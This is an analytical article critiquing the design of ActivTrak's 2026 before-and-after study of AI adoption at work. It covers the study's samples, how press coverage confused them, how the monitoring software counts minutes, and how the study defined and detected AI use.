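# How ActivTrak measured the effects of AI at work: the design of its 2026 before-and-after study

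## The March 2026 study and what it reported

ActivTrak is a software company in Austin, Texas. Employers use its product to record which applications and websites their staff use at work, and for how long. On 11 March 2026 the company published the fifth edition of its annual *State of the Workplace* report. The report found that after people started using AI tools, they spent more time in every category of work that the software measured. ActivTrak based this on 10,584 people at 376 companies, comparing their activity in the 180 days before they started using AI with the 180 days after.

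ActivTrak concluded, "The data is unambiguous: AI does not reduce workloads." This is a claim about AI's effect on how much work people have to do, and the evidence for it is a tally of the time they spent in applications. Whether the tally can support the claim depends on how ActivTrak chose the 10,584 people, how it dated their first use of AI, and what would have happened to their working days without AI.

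### The company and its research arm

ActivTrak has more than 9,500 client organisations and is backed by the investment firms Elsewhere Partners, Sapphire Ventures and Francisco Partners, according to its press release announcing the findings, *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026). The company has changed how it describes its business as the market has changed. In 2020 it sold "workforce productivity and analytics software". On its current *About Us* page, it uses the slogan "The Work Intelligence Company" and offers customers a way to measure AI's impact.

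The ActivTrak Productivity Lab produced the report. ActivTrak launched the Lab in October 2020 to publish research, benchmarks and advice, using data from its customers and outside sources (ActivTrak, 2020). Gabriela Mauch has led the Lab from the start and is now also ActivTrak's Chief Customer Officer. On the Lab's web page, ActivTrak lists "customer value, expansion and growth" among her responsibilities.

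### Four data sets

The 2026 report draws on four bodies of data, which ActivTrak labels A to D.

- **Data Set A**, the main sample, covers 163,638 users at 1,111 companies between 1 January 2023 and 31 December 2025, with more than 443 million hours of recorded activity.
- **Data Set B**, the before-and-after subset, covers 10,584 users at 376 companies.
- **Data Set C** is a survey of ActivTrak's customers at 164 companies, with no published count of respondents.
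- **Data Set D** covers 130,177 users at 401 companies for whom ActivTrak knew the place of work, and it serves only the findings on remote and office work.

Every finding in the report rests on Data Set A unless ActivTrak notes otherwise.

The before-and-after subset includes about 6.5% of the users in the main sample, from about a third of the companies. It averages 28 people per company, compared with 147 in the main sample. Unless the 376 companies in the subset were unusually small, the comparison left out most of their people on record.

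### What changed after adoption

For the before-and-after subset, ActivTrak reported these changes between the 180 days before adoption and the 180 days after:

- time in every measured work category rose, by between 27% and 346%;
- time in email rose 104%;
- time in chat and messaging rose 145%;
- time in business management tools (a group in which *The Wall Street Journal* placed human-resources and accounting software) rose 94%;
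- collaboration time rose 5%;
- no category fell.

Collaboration time rose 5%, which is outside the range of 27% to 346%, so it cannot be one of the "work categories" in the first line. It is a broader measure that, by ActivTrak's definition, includes chat and messaging as well as meeting software. It is not obvious how one part of it could grow by 145% while the whole grew by 5%, and the report does not explain this. ActivTrak also did not name the categories that rose 27% and 346%.

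ActivTrak concluded that people use AI as "an additional productivity layer" on top of their existing work, and its report says "there is no evidence that AI frees capacity at this time". Landymore's *AI Is Forcing Employees to Work Harder Than Ever* quotes a different account that Mauch gave *The Wall Street Journal*, in which AI does create efficiency, but "the capacity it frees up immediately gets repurposed into doing other work". The subset's figures can't show which account is right, because both would produce more minutes in email and chat.

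A before-and-after study of AI at work measures the same people before and after they start using AI and treats the difference as the effect of AI. That difference also includes the effects of anything else that changed over those months. Researchers therefore look for a comparison group of similar people who did not adopt AI and subtract that group's change from the adopters' change, a method known as difference-in-differences. ActivTrak published no comparison group for its 10,584 users. *Adoption of Generative AI in the Workplace* (Counts, 2026) applied difference-in-differences to Microsoft 365 activity. Among people who used the AI system more than 100 times in 20 weeks, actions in applications such as Word rose 21.2% and actions in communication applications rose 7.1%. These percentages are not directly comparable with ActivTrak's, because they count actions and ActivTrak measured time.

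### Which figures belong to which data

Most of the report's other well-known numbers do not come from the before-and-after subset, as the table shows. ActivTrak defines productive time as time spent in applications and sites that count as work. Multitasking time is the part of productive time that people spend switching rapidly between activities, and focused time is the part without switching or collaboration.

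| Figure | Data set | What ActivTrak compared |
|---|---|---|
| Every work category up 27% to 346%; collaboration time up 5% | B (10,584 users) | The 180 days before and after adoption |
| Workday 2% shorter, from 8 h 53 min to 8 h 44 min | A (163,638 users) | 2023 with 2025 |
| Productive time up 5%, to 6 h 36 min a day | A | 2023 with 2025 |
| Collaboration time up 34%, to 52 min a day | A | 2023 with 2025 |
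| Multitasking time up 12%, to 1 h 33 min a day | A | 2023 with 2025 |
| Productive time up 46% on Saturdays and 58% on Sundays | A | 2023 with 2025 |
| Share of employees using AI up from 53% to 80% | A | 2023 with 2025 |
| AI users' focused time down 9%, non-users' almost unchanged | A | AI users with non-users |
| Half of respondents do not measure AI's impact on their workforce | C (164 companies) | Answers to a customer survey |
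| Remote-only workers log the most productive time, 7 h 1 min a day | D (130,177 users) | Places of work |

The rows comparing 2023 with 2025 show three-year trends, not the effect of adopting AI. Each row covers everyone in the main sample, both AI users and non-users, so anything that changed at those companies in the meantime could have caused the difference. ActivTrak attributes the decline in focus to collaboration tools and hybrid work as well as to AI.

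The 443 million hours recorded for 163,638 people average about 2,700 hours each. At roughly seven recorded hours a day, that is about a year and a half of work, or half the period. Many of the people in the 2025 averages were therefore probably not in the 2023 averages, so part of any trend may reflect a change in who was measured.

People also spent little of the day in AI tools. That time grew eightfold as a share of all hours, but only from 0.1% to 0.8%, or a little over three minutes of a seven-hour day. Such brief use is weak grounds for crediting AI with the 13 extra minutes of daily collaboration that the main sample gained over the same years, though three minutes with a chatbot could in principle lead to much more activity.

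Collaboration time is the clearest example of why the data set matters. The report gives two figures for it, 34% in the main sample and 5% in the before-and-after subset. Treating the 34% as AI's effect on collaboration would give a figure nearly seven times as large as the one ActivTrak found when it compared people before and after they adopted AI.

The company did little to prevent that reading. It ends the first paragraph of its press release with the claim that AI is increasing "the speed, density and complexity of work". In the next sentences, it presents the 34% rise in collaboration, the 12% rise in multitasking and the growth in weekend work as if they proved it.

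### How 10,584 people became 164,000

The same press release helps explain a mistake repeated throughout the coverage. Its first paragraph gives the size of the main sample, 163,638 employees. The release reports the increases "after AI adoption" further down, without a sample size, and gives the figure of 10,584 only in a footnote at the end.

Several writers then linked the figure of 164,000 workers to the before-and-after design. Landymore's article for the technology site Futurism describes an analysis of "over 164,000 workers" and says that ActivTrak examined their activity 180 days before and after they started using AI. The cryptocurrency news site ForkLog reported in *Study Reveals Increased Workload Following AI Adoption* that analysts compared the six months before and after AI adoption across 164,000 employees at 1,111 companies. Small (2026), in *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier*,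 a short item for Entrepreneur, attributed the email and chat results to "an analysis of 164,000 workers" and did not mention the 180 days.

In *Why Hasn’t AI Made Work Easier?*, Cal Newport, a writer on technology and office work, gave the sample as 164,000 workers and praised the study for tracking individual AI users for 180 days before and 180 days after adoption, "providing clear insight into what changed". The study tracked only about one in fifteen of those workers this way. Newport also presented focused work as the one category that had not intensified, citing the 9% fall among AI users. That figure comes from the report's comparison of AI users with non-users, which is separate from the before-and-after analysis.

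Getting the sample size right did not guarantee getting the rest right. Burleigh (2026), in *AI promised supreme productivity, but it’s actually straining workloads for employees*, written for Fortune, correctly gave 10,584 users for the before-and-after results. The article then explained that employees had sacrificed deep thinking to make room for their longer routine tasks, and offered as evidence a 9% drop in the length of the average focused session. That drop, from 14 minutes 23 seconds to 13 minutes 7 seconds, is a 2023-to-2025 trend in the main sample. (It is also a different 9% from Newport's, which refers to AI users' total focused time per day. The two are easy to confuse.)

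Williams (2026) covered the study in *AI speeds up workdays but doesn't lighten workloads*, published by the trade site IT Brief the day after the release. The article said the before-and-after results came from "an analytical subset covering 376 companies and 10,584 users", so a careful reader could tell the samples apart.

The error matters less for statistical precision than for whom the result seems to describe. Ten thousand people are normally plenty for estimating an average, and following fifteen times as many would not make a study without a comparison group any better at isolating cause. If ActivTrak had followed all 164,000 people through adoption, its finding would have covered everyone in the main sample. It followed 6.5% of them, and how it chose them could have affected the result.

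### What ActivTrak did not publish

The report gives almost no information about how the before-and-after subset was chosen. Its methodology section covers the subset in one table row, which lists the number of companies, the number of users, and a note that the analysis "compares users 180 days before and after AI adoption". The PDF edition, ActivTrak's *2026 State of the Workplace* (2026), follows the same outline and leaves about a page for methodology between the last findings and the glossary.

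The web version of the report contains none of the following for the subset:

- **A regression**, or any other statistical adjustment that would separate the start of AI use from the season, a change of role or a busy year at the company.
- **Margins of error**, which would show how far the 104% or the 346% might move with a different draw of people.
- **Selection rules**. ActivTrak does not explain why these 10,584 users qualified and other AI users in the main sample did not.
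- **Baseline minutes**. There is no figure for how long people spent in email before adoption, so a reader cannot turn "up 104%" into time.

The missing baselines are the oddest of these omissions, because ActivTrak did publish minutes for the main sample, where the 34% rise in collaboration time was 13 minutes a day. It gave no minutes for the far larger percentages in the before-and-after subset. ActivTrak also didn't report the number of work categories, or whether it calculated the percentages by averaging each person's change or by adding up everyone's time first. If it averaged each person's change, a few people who had barely used an application before adoption could have made the average very high.

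Because of these gaps, an outsider cannot reproduce the result or test how fragile it is, so "unambiguous" is a strong word for it. The figures may still be correct. Companies often publish research for a business audience without technical appendices, and ActivTrak may well have run checks that it did not publish.

### What ActivTrak has to sell

The report's central recommendation concerns what ActivTrak calls the "AI Measurement Gap", the distance between how widely organisations have adopted AI and how well they can measure its effects on work. ActivTrak describes closing this gap as the main leadership challenge of 2026, and it sells software for doing so. In a company blog post on the findings, *What 443M Hours of Work Data Tells Us About AI Adoption*, Sarah Altemus, a manager at the Lab, moves from the results to the measurement problem and then to a forthcoming product, a dashboard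 that she promises will show "where AI usage drives real ROI" (return on investment).

On 8 April, four weeks after the report, ActivTrak (2026) introduced AI Insights, a paid add-on, as a way to "address this gap", and cited the report's figures on the spread of AI tools in support. On its sales page, *AI Insights That Show the Real Impact on Work*, ActivTrak offers to establish whether AI is improving performance, "not just increasing activity". That distinction is fair, but ActivTrak overlooked it in the March report when it concluded from more recorded activity that workloads had not fallen.

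ActivTrak's commercial interest is a reason to want the missing details, but it doesn't justify presuming the numbers false. That interest also doesn't clearly favour the result ActivTrak reported. The company gains from any finding that makes AI's effects look large and hard to see without software. A report that AI had freed an hour a day would have helped it about as much, and ActivTrak promises on its AI Insights page to quantify "capacity gains created by AI-enabled work".

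Figures the Lab published in July complicate the idea that AI simply adds work. ActivTrak's *Only 2% of Workforce Has Reached the Stage Where AI Transforms Workflows* (2026) covered 120,620 workers. The small group with AI built into several steps of their work averaged a shorter workday (6 hours 46 minutes) than people who used AI for single tasks (7 hours 5 minutes). ActivTrak suggested that deep use of AI may go with efficiency "rather than overwork".

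## How the software turns computer use into minutes of work

ActivTrak's figures all start with data from the agent, a small program that employers install on their staff's computers. As ActivTrak describes the process, the agent records which application or website a person is using and whether they are typing or clicking, then sends this data to ActivTrak's servers. Software there combines each person's data from different devices, removes duplicates and sorts the time into categories.

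At the basic level of detail on ActivTrak's *Account Configuration Page*, employers see application names, website domains and the minutes spent in each. Screenshots are an add-on. The log can show that someone spent twelve minutes in Outlook, but not whether they were answering a client or deleting newsletters.

### Active, passive and uncounted minutes

The software counts time as active while someone is using the keyboard or mouse. By default, the first two minutes without input also count as active, according to ActivTrak's *Glossary* of time measures. After that, time counts as passive, a category ActivTrak intends to cover reading, watching and listening. When the passive limit runs out, the software stops counting until the person uses the keyboard or mouse again.

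The software gives passive minutes the same label as the person's last activity. In an example from ActivTrak's *Active Time and Passive Time*, an employee leaves Excel open and takes an eight-minute break. All eight minutes count as productive because the employer has set longer limits than the default. ActivTrak says it limits passive time because it cannot tell exactly what people are doing during it.

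The company's help pages give two different figures for the default limit. In the *Glossary*, a 15-minute break consists of two active minutes, three passive minutes and ten that don't count, so counting stops five minutes after the last input. In *Active Time and Passive Time*, the same settings produce two active minutes and then five passive ones, so counting stops after seven. Five minutes is more likely to be right, because ActivTrak also counts a break as beginning after five minutes by default.

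The passive limit also applies during calls. In the seven-minute example, an employee called Rebecca is in a Zoom meeting and stops touching her computer to listen to a colleague, and the software stops counting before the meeting ends. Insightful, a rival product, has a setting that detects when people are using a microphone or camera and counts them as active during calls. ActivTrak instead recommends a passive limit of five to ten minutes, on the grounds that most passive episodes last less than ten. Under that limit, someone who sits and listens to an hour-long presentation still gets no credit for most of it, while a colleague who moves the mouse every four minutes gets credit for the whole hour.

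The software also caps active time, by default at 60 minutes for a single activity, to defeat "mouse jigglers", devices or programs that fake movement. In ActivTrak's example, the software logs only 60 minutes for a jiggler that runs for 8 hours 22 minutes. Taken literally, the cap would also halve the time recorded for one of the company's own examples of focused work, an analyst who spends two uninterrupted hours on a financial model in Excel.

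### What counts as productive

Every application and website can have a productivity status (productive, unproductive or undefined) and a category, such as "email" or "chat and messaging". An employer's administrators can set both, and can vary them by team. For example, they can label a social media site productive for marketing staff and unproductive for engineers.

ActivTrak's automatic labels cover over 90% of activity time, according to its *Activity Classification*. The company derives these labels from anonymized customer data, and employers can override them.

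A tool that nobody has labelled is undefined, and time in it doesn't count as productive. A newly adopted AI tool could start out undefined, though the automatic labels probably cover one as popular as ChatGPT. Once an administrator labels the tool, the label applies to past and future use. Labelling a tool late therefore shouldn't create an artificial jump in productive time, provided that ActivTrak extracted its data afterwards.

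The labelled minutes add up as follows:

- Screen time = productive time + unproductive time + undefined time
- Productive time = focused time + collaboration time + multitasking time
- Work time = productive time + offline meetings

Categories such as email overlap with the terms in the second equation. A minute in Outlook always counts as email, but it can also count as focused time or multitasking time. Adding email time to focused time would therefore count some minutes twice.

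Offline meetings appear only if the employer has connected a calendar. By default, an event needs at least two attendees and can last up to eight hours, and it fills gaps when the computer was idle. These minutes count as work time but never as productive time, the measure behind most of the March report. So if a team moved its weekly meeting from a conference room to Zoom, its productive time and collaboration time would both rise, even though it met no more than before.

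### Focus, collaboration and multitasking

Collaboration time, the simplest of the three parts of productive time, covers only chat and meeting software by default. It excludes email, although ActivTrak's *Glossary* for its customizable reports lists email among collaborative activities.

ActivTrak measures multitasking time by detecting what it calls attention shifts. Under the default rule in its *Insights Data Glossary*, a shift occurs when someone uses more than two applications or sites, or more than four screens, within a minute. The software counts the three minutes after each shift, which ActivTrak calls "attention residue", as multitasking time, except that the last activity in that period counts for at most 60 seconds.

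Focused time is the productive time left over, so it covers more than its name suggests. The company describes it as uninterrupted work in a single application, but using two applications in a minute doesn't trigger an attention shift, and ActivTrak's *Insights Configuration* counts consecutive minutes without shifts as focused time. Someone could therefore switch between a spreadsheet and an inbox all morning and have the whole morning counted as focused time, as long as they didn't open too many windows at once. An hour spent answering email would also count.

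Gabriela Mauch introduced the three-way split in ActivTrak's *The Science of Tracking Productive Time Across Your Team*, where she warned readers not to assume that focused time is more productive and advised against comparing the split across dissimilar roles. In the March report, her Lab describes the same measure as "eroding" across 1,111 companies.

It is less clear how the software classifies a chat message sent while someone is switching rapidly between applications. The *Insights Data Glossary* excludes chat and meeting software from multitasking time, but in ActivTrak's general *Glossary*, the example of multitasking is a project manager who switches between email, project software and chat. Altemus also gives messaging during a meeting as an example in *Part 3* of a guide to the March findings.

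Most likely, opening the chat window can contribute to an attention shift, while the time spent in it still counts as collaboration. This reading fits the most specific definition and ActivTrak's own example of a shift, a move from email to PowerPoint to Slack.

The answer may help explain why chat and messaging rose 145% after adoption while collaboration time rose only 5%. No category fell, so a drop in meetings can't have offset the growth in chat. If all chat counts as collaboration, employers kept the default categories and both percentages compare total minutes, then chat made up at most about 3.4% of collaboration time before adoption (5 divided by 145), which is very little for office workers. If the software instead counts chat during rapid switching as multitasking, chat could have grown a great deal without appearing in collaboration time.

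### One hour, minute by minute

The table shows computer use from ten to eleven o'clock by Dana, an invented payroll analyst whose employer has kept the default settings. Her time is calculated with the five-minute limit applied and all chat counted as collaboration.

| Time | What Dana does | Active | Passive | Uncounted | What the software records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00–10:04 | Tries a scheduling tool that has no label yet | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 min undefined |
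| 10:04–10:10 | Chats with a colleague | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 min collaboration |
| 10:10–10:16 | Switches rapidly between email, payroll software and a spreadsheet, with a minute of chat along the way | 6 | 0 | 0 | 5 min multitasking, 1 min collaboration |
| 10:16–10:31 | Joins a video call and listens without touching the mouse | 2 | 3 | 10 | 5 min collaboration |
| 10:31–10:50 | Works in the spreadsheet | 19 | 0 | 0 | 19 min focused |
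| 10:50–11:00 | Gets coffee, leaving the spreadsheet open | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 min focused |
| Total | | 39 | 6 | 15 | 45 min of screen time |

Dana's productive time is 41 minutes: 24 focused, 12 in collaboration and 5 multitasking. Adding the 4 undefined minutes brings her screen time to 45 minutes. The remaining 15 minutes of the hour count toward neither total.

She actually worked for 50 minutes and rested for 10. The software did not count ten minutes of the call or any of her time in the new tool as productive, but it counted five minutes of her coffee break as focused work. If the limit is really seven minutes, the software would count two more minutes each of the call and the coffee break, bringing her productive time to 45 minutes.

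If the call was on her calendar and the calendar was connected to the software, the ten missing minutes could count as an offline meeting. That would raise her work time to 51 minutes, but her collaboration time would still be 12 minutes.

The order of events also affects the count. The call followed the rapid switching, and time in meeting software can't count as multitasking. If Dana had gone straight back to the spreadsheet instead, ActivTrak would have counted up to a minute of that work as multitasking because of the attention residue.

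### Workdays, focus efficiency and utilization

ActivTrak defines the workday as the time between the first and last activity on a person's computer, including lunch, breaks and anything else in between. Someone who starts at 8 a.m., stops at 5 p.m. and answers one email at 9 p.m. has a 13-hour workday by this measure.

Focus efficiency is focused time divided by screen time. The averages ActivTrak published for 2025 are consistent with this formula. Productive time was 6 hours 36 minutes, or 396 minutes. Subtracting 52 minutes of collaboration and 93 of multitasking leaves 251 minutes of focused time. Productive time was 95% of screen time, so screen time was about 417 minutes. Dividing 251 by 417 gives 60%, the figure in the report.

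So the equations hold, at least for the main sample. They also show that the software recorded nothing for about 1 hour 47 minutes of the average workday of 8 hours 44 minutes.

Focus efficiency is a ratio, so it can fall even when people focus almost as much as before. Between 2023 and 2025 it dropped from 63% to 60%, a relative fall of about 5%, while focused time fell by only four minutes a day, or 2%. Most of the drop to a "three-year low" therefore came from growth in the rest of screen time, mainly collaboration and multitasking.

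Utilization compares a person's daily productive time with a goal that the employer sets. The default goal is 7 hours, and anyone within 20% of it (5 hours 36 minutes to 8 hours 24 minutes) counts as healthy. People above that range are "overutilized" and those below it are "underutilized". Accounts that predate 6 November 2024 have a default goal of 6 hours, and for those on the Professional and Premium plans the default margin is 30%. A person with eight productive hours in a day is therefore healthy under the newer defaults but overutilized under the older ones.

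In the report, the share of overutilized employees fell from 12% to 7%, which could be partly because accounts with higher goals were added. Higher goals can't fully explain the drop, because they would have raised the underutilized share, which also fell.

Daily averages also depend on which days are counted. Unless an employer has linked its HR system or uses work schedules, a day counts only if the person logs a minimum amount of productive time, and ActivTrak recommends a minimum of two hours. In the company's examples, 40 productive hours over five days average 8 hours a day. With no minimum, a brief weekend login adds a sixth day and lowers the average to 6.7 hours. With a five-hour minimum, someone who spreads the same 40 hours over seven days may have only three days that qualify, which raises the average to 13.3 hours.

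The report's average of 4 hours 37 minutes of productive time on Saturdays can hardly include everyone who took the day off. It must cover only people who worked that day, so the 46% increase means that those people worked longer, not that more people worked on Saturdays. To support its comment that this "isn't a story about a small group of workaholics", ActivTrak would need a count of weekend workers, which it left out of the report.

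### When an employer changes the settings

The settings suit the product's main purpose. Managers use dashboards such as ActivTrak's *Focus & Collaboration* to compare their own teams with their own goals, and a support desk and a design studio may reasonably want different rules. Pooling data from hundreds of companies is harder, because the same activity may count as collaboration at one company and focus at another.

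| Setting | Default | What the employer can choose | Does a change alter past data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of passive time | 2 minutes | 1 to 10 minutes | No |
| End of passive time | 5 minutes | 0 to 30 minutes, or no limit | No |
| Cap on active time in one activity | 60 minutes | 30 to 120 minutes, or no cap | No |
| Offline meetings | At least 2 attendees, at most 8 hours | Other limits | No |
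| Status of an application or site | Automatic label | Productive or unproductive, by team if needed | Yes |
| What counts as collaboration | Chat and meeting software | Other categories | Yes |
| Attention shift | More than 2 applications or 4 screens in a minute | Other thresholds | Yes |
| Healthy utilization | Within 20% of the goal | Within 10% to 80% | Yes |

Settings whose changes don't apply to past data cause problems for a before-and-after comparison. If Dana's employer raised the passive limit from 5 minutes to 30, an identical hour would contain 56 productive minutes instead of 41, an increase of 37%. Her collaboration time would rise from 12 minutes to 22 because the whole call would count, and her whole coffee break would count as focused work.

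If a company made this change while its staff were taking up AI, AI would appear to have added work. One such company would barely move an average across 376 companies, so the settings can't explain ActivTrak's results unless many employers changed them at about the same time. ActivTrak did not say in the report whether the Lab applied the same settings to all the companies before comparing them.

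ActivTrak changed its measurement method partway through the three years. Since June 2024, when someone works on several devices, the software has ended the activity on one as soon as activity begins on another, so the same minutes aren't counted twice. Before then, customers typically set it to ignore remote-desktop programs, which made time in those programs look like time offline. The change could have lowered recorded time for some people by removing duplicates and raised it for others by counting their remote sessions. The report's methodology notes include no adjustment for this change.

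## What counts as adopting AI, and who was in the sample

An employer's settings affect how many minutes the software counts, and the adoption date determines whether those minutes fall "before" or "after". ActivTrak needed an adoption date for each of the 10,584 people in the before-and-after subset because both 180-day windows are measured from it.

The adoption date could be the day someone first opens an AI site, even for a minute. It could also be the start of the first month in which they use AI regularly, or the day their employer rolls out an AI tool, whether or not they use it. Suppose Dana, the invented payroll analyst, tries ChatGPT on 3 February and uses it occasionally through the spring. On 1 June she starts using it most days, and on 1 September her employer gives everyone a licence for Microsoft's Copilot.

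| Dana's adoption date | AI use in the 180 days before | AI use in the 180 days after |
|---|---|---|
| First visit, 3 February | None | Four months occasional, two months regular |
| Regular use, 1 June | Four months occasional | Six months regular |
| Employer's rollout, 1 September | Three months occasional, three months regular | Six months regular |

Counting from Dana's first visit gives the cleanest "before" window but puts four months of dabbling into the "after" window. Counting from the rollout date helps in working out cause, because Dana didn't choose that date, but it would partly compare one period of her regular AI use with another.

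ActivTrak specified none of these in the March report, and the footnote in its press release refers only to "AI adoption". The closest definition is in ActivTrak's glossary for AI Insights, the add-on it launched in April, which defines an AI user as anyone with "at least some" AI activity in the chosen period. If the Lab applied the same rule in March, the adoption date was the first recorded visit. This is the most likely reading because it needs no cutoff for regular use.

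It would also include people who barely adopted AI. In the main sample, 9% of AI users logged AI time in only one month, which the report's list of key findings shortens to "used it once". Unless the Lab screened these people out, their "after" window would contain about five months with no recorded AI use. By contrast, 39% of AI users had logged AI time for at least 13 months in a row.

### Which AI use the software can see

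ActivTrak's documentation of AI detection describes AI Insights, which came out after the March report, so the Lab's rules may have differed. In AI Insights, a standalone tool such as ChatGPT counts as AI only if it is labeled productive and belongs to a category the employer has selected, by default "AI Tools & Assistants" (ActivTrak). An employer that labels ChatGPT unproductive would therefore remove ChatGPT users from the adoption figures, although they would still appear on a separate dashboard for unapproved tools.

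In November 2023, more than ten months after the report's data begin, ActivTrak announced automatic detection of AI tools and said it accurately identified over 90% of AI tools and websites (ActivTrak, 2023). AI use in the earlier months could still have been identified, because the labels also apply to past activity.

| Kind of AI use | What the software recorded in 2023–2025 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT or Gemini in a browser | AI time, if the site had the right label |
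| A separate AI application, such as the coding tool Cursor | AI time, if the application had the right label |
| AI built into email or a word processor | Time in email or the word processor |
| AI on a phone | Nothing |
| An agent working in the background | Whatever the person was doing meanwhile |
| AI use before the employer installed ActivTrak | Nothing |

The software can miss even AI use in a browser because, according to ActivTrak, it sometimes can't identify the open site and logs the activity as "URL unavailable". ActivTrak offers the software for Windows, Mac and Chrome OS, so it doesn't record questions typed into an AI tool on a phone.

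The largest gap is built-in AI, such as Copilot in Microsoft 365 and Gemini in Google Workspace. In a release note of 29 May 2026, ActivTrak (2026) still listed measurement of these two tools as "coming soon". It went live on 12 November, according to Releasebot's *ActivTrak Release Notes* (2026), which republishes the company's announcements. Even then, it covered only Windows computers with a browser extension, and only websites on a published list. ActivTrak acknowledged in the same announcement that a team drafting with Gemini inside Google Docs had not previously shown up as AI users.

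This could make the adoption date wrong. Someone who had drafted emails with Copilot in Outlook for a year and then opened ChatGPT would look like a new adopter on that day, and any effect Copilot had already had on their email would be included in the "before" figure. A colleague who used Copilot only in Outlook would look like a non-user.

Agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, also distort the measurements. If Dana hands an agent a two-hour job and clears her inbox while it runs, the software records two hours of email and a minute or two of AI. Her email time goes up because AI took over other work. ActivTrak plans to add two more levels of use to AI Insights for people who delegate work this way, but it doesn't measure them yet. This gap probably mattered less in 2023 than it does now.

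### 80% of employees, or 43%

In March, ActivTrak wrote of "near universal adoption", with 80% of employees using AI. By August, its chief executive, Farris (2026), was describing AI users as "a minority at 43%" in *ActivTrak CEO*, a commentary for Fortune. Her figure came from the Lab's summer analysis, which followed 120,620 people at 1,009 organisations from the last quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026.

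AI use is very unlikely to have halved in a few months. Part of the gap may come from the figures covering periods of different lengths. If the 80% includes everyone who used AI at any point in 2025, someone who opened ChatGPT once that March would count, but would be a non-user in a figure for a later quarter.

That can explain only part of the gap. Altemus (2026) reported in *Productivity Lab Findings* that 82.2% of AI users in one quarter were still using it in the next, so just under 8% of the workforce stopped using it each quarter. Even if a new user replaced each of them, only about 65% of the workforce would have used AI at some point in a year. The remaining 15 points must come from something else, such as which tools counted, which people the Lab included, or people starting and stopping more often during 2025.

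ActivTrak's figure for 2023 also changed between reports. According to HRTechEdge, the company's previous annual report put AI use at 58% of employees, up 107% in a year, which implies about 28% in 2023. The March 2026 report gives 53% for 2023. ActivTrak could have used a different sample or applied a longer list of recognised AI tools to old records. In the second case, some people's first recorded use of AI would have moved to an earlier date.

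Surveys give lower numbers than 80%, even with generous definitions.

| Source | Who counts as an AI user | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ActivTrak, March 2026 | Not defined | 80% |
| Altemus, second quarter of 2026 | Anyone with recorded AI use | 43% |
| Gallup survey, late 2025 | US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 51% |
| The same survey, jobs that people could do remotely | As above | 66% |
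| Northeastern University survey, summer 2026 | US workers who use AI for work at least monthly | 45% |

The Gallup figures come from Kemp's *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4*, and the Northeastern figure comes from *AI and Time at Work* by Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026). Survey respondents can count AI they use on their phones or inside Word, which ActivTrak's software missed, so ActivTrak's figure should, if anything, be lower than the surveys' figures. It is higher, which suggests a very low bar for counting as a user, an unusually AI-friendly set of employers, or both. However, software also records brief visits that people forget.

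The March report contains another hint that people needed little AI use to count as adopters. ChatGPT had the most hours of any AI tool, 27 times as many as second-place Cursor, but Microsoft had the most users. Every Microsoft tool must have had less than a 27th of ChatGPT's hours. If one tool, such as Copilot, accounts for Microsoft's lead in users, its average user spent less than a 27th as long in it as the average ChatGPT user spent in ChatGPT. Many of those people may have opened it only briefly, or used it mainly inside Word, where ActivTrak's software couldn't detect it.

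### Stages, and light, regular and heavy use

The summer analysis sorted people by three things: how often they used AI, what share of their productive time they spent in AI tools, and how many times a day they started a session. The glossary gives these cutoffs, which match the shorter definitions that Altemus published:

| Stage | Days with AI use | Share of productive time in AI tools | Sessions a day |
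|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no usage | None | 0% | 0 |
| 1: research assistance | Under half of workdays | Any | Any |
| 1: research assistance | At least half | Up to 10% | Any |
| 2: task execution | At least half | Over 10%, up to 20% | Any |
| 2: task execution | At least half | Over 20% | Up to 5 |
| 2: task execution | Every workday | Up to 10% | Any |
| 2: task execution | Every workday | Over 10% | Up to 5 |
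| 3: workflow integration | At least half | Over 20% | More than 5 |
| 3: workflow integration | Every workday | Over 10% | More than 5 |

Ten percent of seven productive hours is 42 minutes a day. In the second quarter of 2026, 26.8% of the workforce was in stage 1, 13.9% in stage 2 and 2.0% in stage 3.

The cutoffs are too crude to support the stage names. Someone who asks ChatGPT one quick question every workday is in stage 2, which ActivTrak describes as using AI to draft, analyse or refine work. A colleague who spends 40 minutes with it on four days out of five is in stage 1, the stage for people still trying AI out. If "every workday" is taken literally, a single day without AI can also move a person down a stage.

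ActivTrak has since added a fourth criterion, whether a person mainly uses standalone or built-in AI. In the glossary's example, two people each use AI regularly, for 25% of their time and in three sessions a day. The one who uses ChatGPT is in stage 2, and the one who uses Copilot in Word and Excel is in stage 3. Stage counts from before and after this change aren't comparable.

In October the Lab switched to minutes. ActivTrak's *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026) covered 9,140 knowledge workers at 467 companies between 1 April and 25 September. Patel (2026), who covered the report for Tech Times, gave the thresholds:

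- **Light users** spent less than 10 minutes a day in AI tools.
- **Regular users** spent 10 to 45 minutes.
- **Heavy users** spent more than 45 minutes, across at least five sessions.

"Regular" refers to the share of days with any AI use in the stages, but to minutes per day in the October report. The October report's three groups also leave out anyone who spends an hour a day with AI in two long sittings.

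The October report compares people who use built-in AI with people who use AI in a browser, even though its data end seven weeks before ActivTrak released detection of built-in AI to customers. The Lab may have had a test version or may have defined built-in AI another way.

### Three or four minutes a day

In 2025 people spent an average of 0.8% of their screen time in AI tools, or 3.3 minutes a day. If that average includes the 20% of employees who didn't use AI, the users among them averaged 1%, or 4.2 minutes. (ActivTrak's breakdown by company size gives only 0.6% to 0.7% for every size. Those figures can't average out to 0.8%, so they probably cover a different period.)

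Across the three years, 57% of users spent less than 1% of their hours in AI tools. Only 3% were in what ActivTrak calls the "sweet spot" of 7% to 10%, or 29 to 42 minutes a day. That group would account for at least a fifth of all the time spent in AI tools.

Three to four minutes a day adds up to between seven and nine hours over a 180-day window with about 129 working days, so a typical adopter in the main sample would have spent roughly one working day using AI in half a year. This person is a light user by the October thresholds, and is in stage 1 by the summer definitions unless they used AI every workday. People in the before-and-after subset may have spent more time using AI, but ActivTrak published no AI minutes for them.

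Time in AI tools directly accounts for little of the extra work in the main sample. It grew by about three minutes a day between 2023 and 2025, while productive time grew by 19 minutes. For AI to explain all of that growth, each extra minute in an AI tool would have had to lead to more than five minutes of other work.

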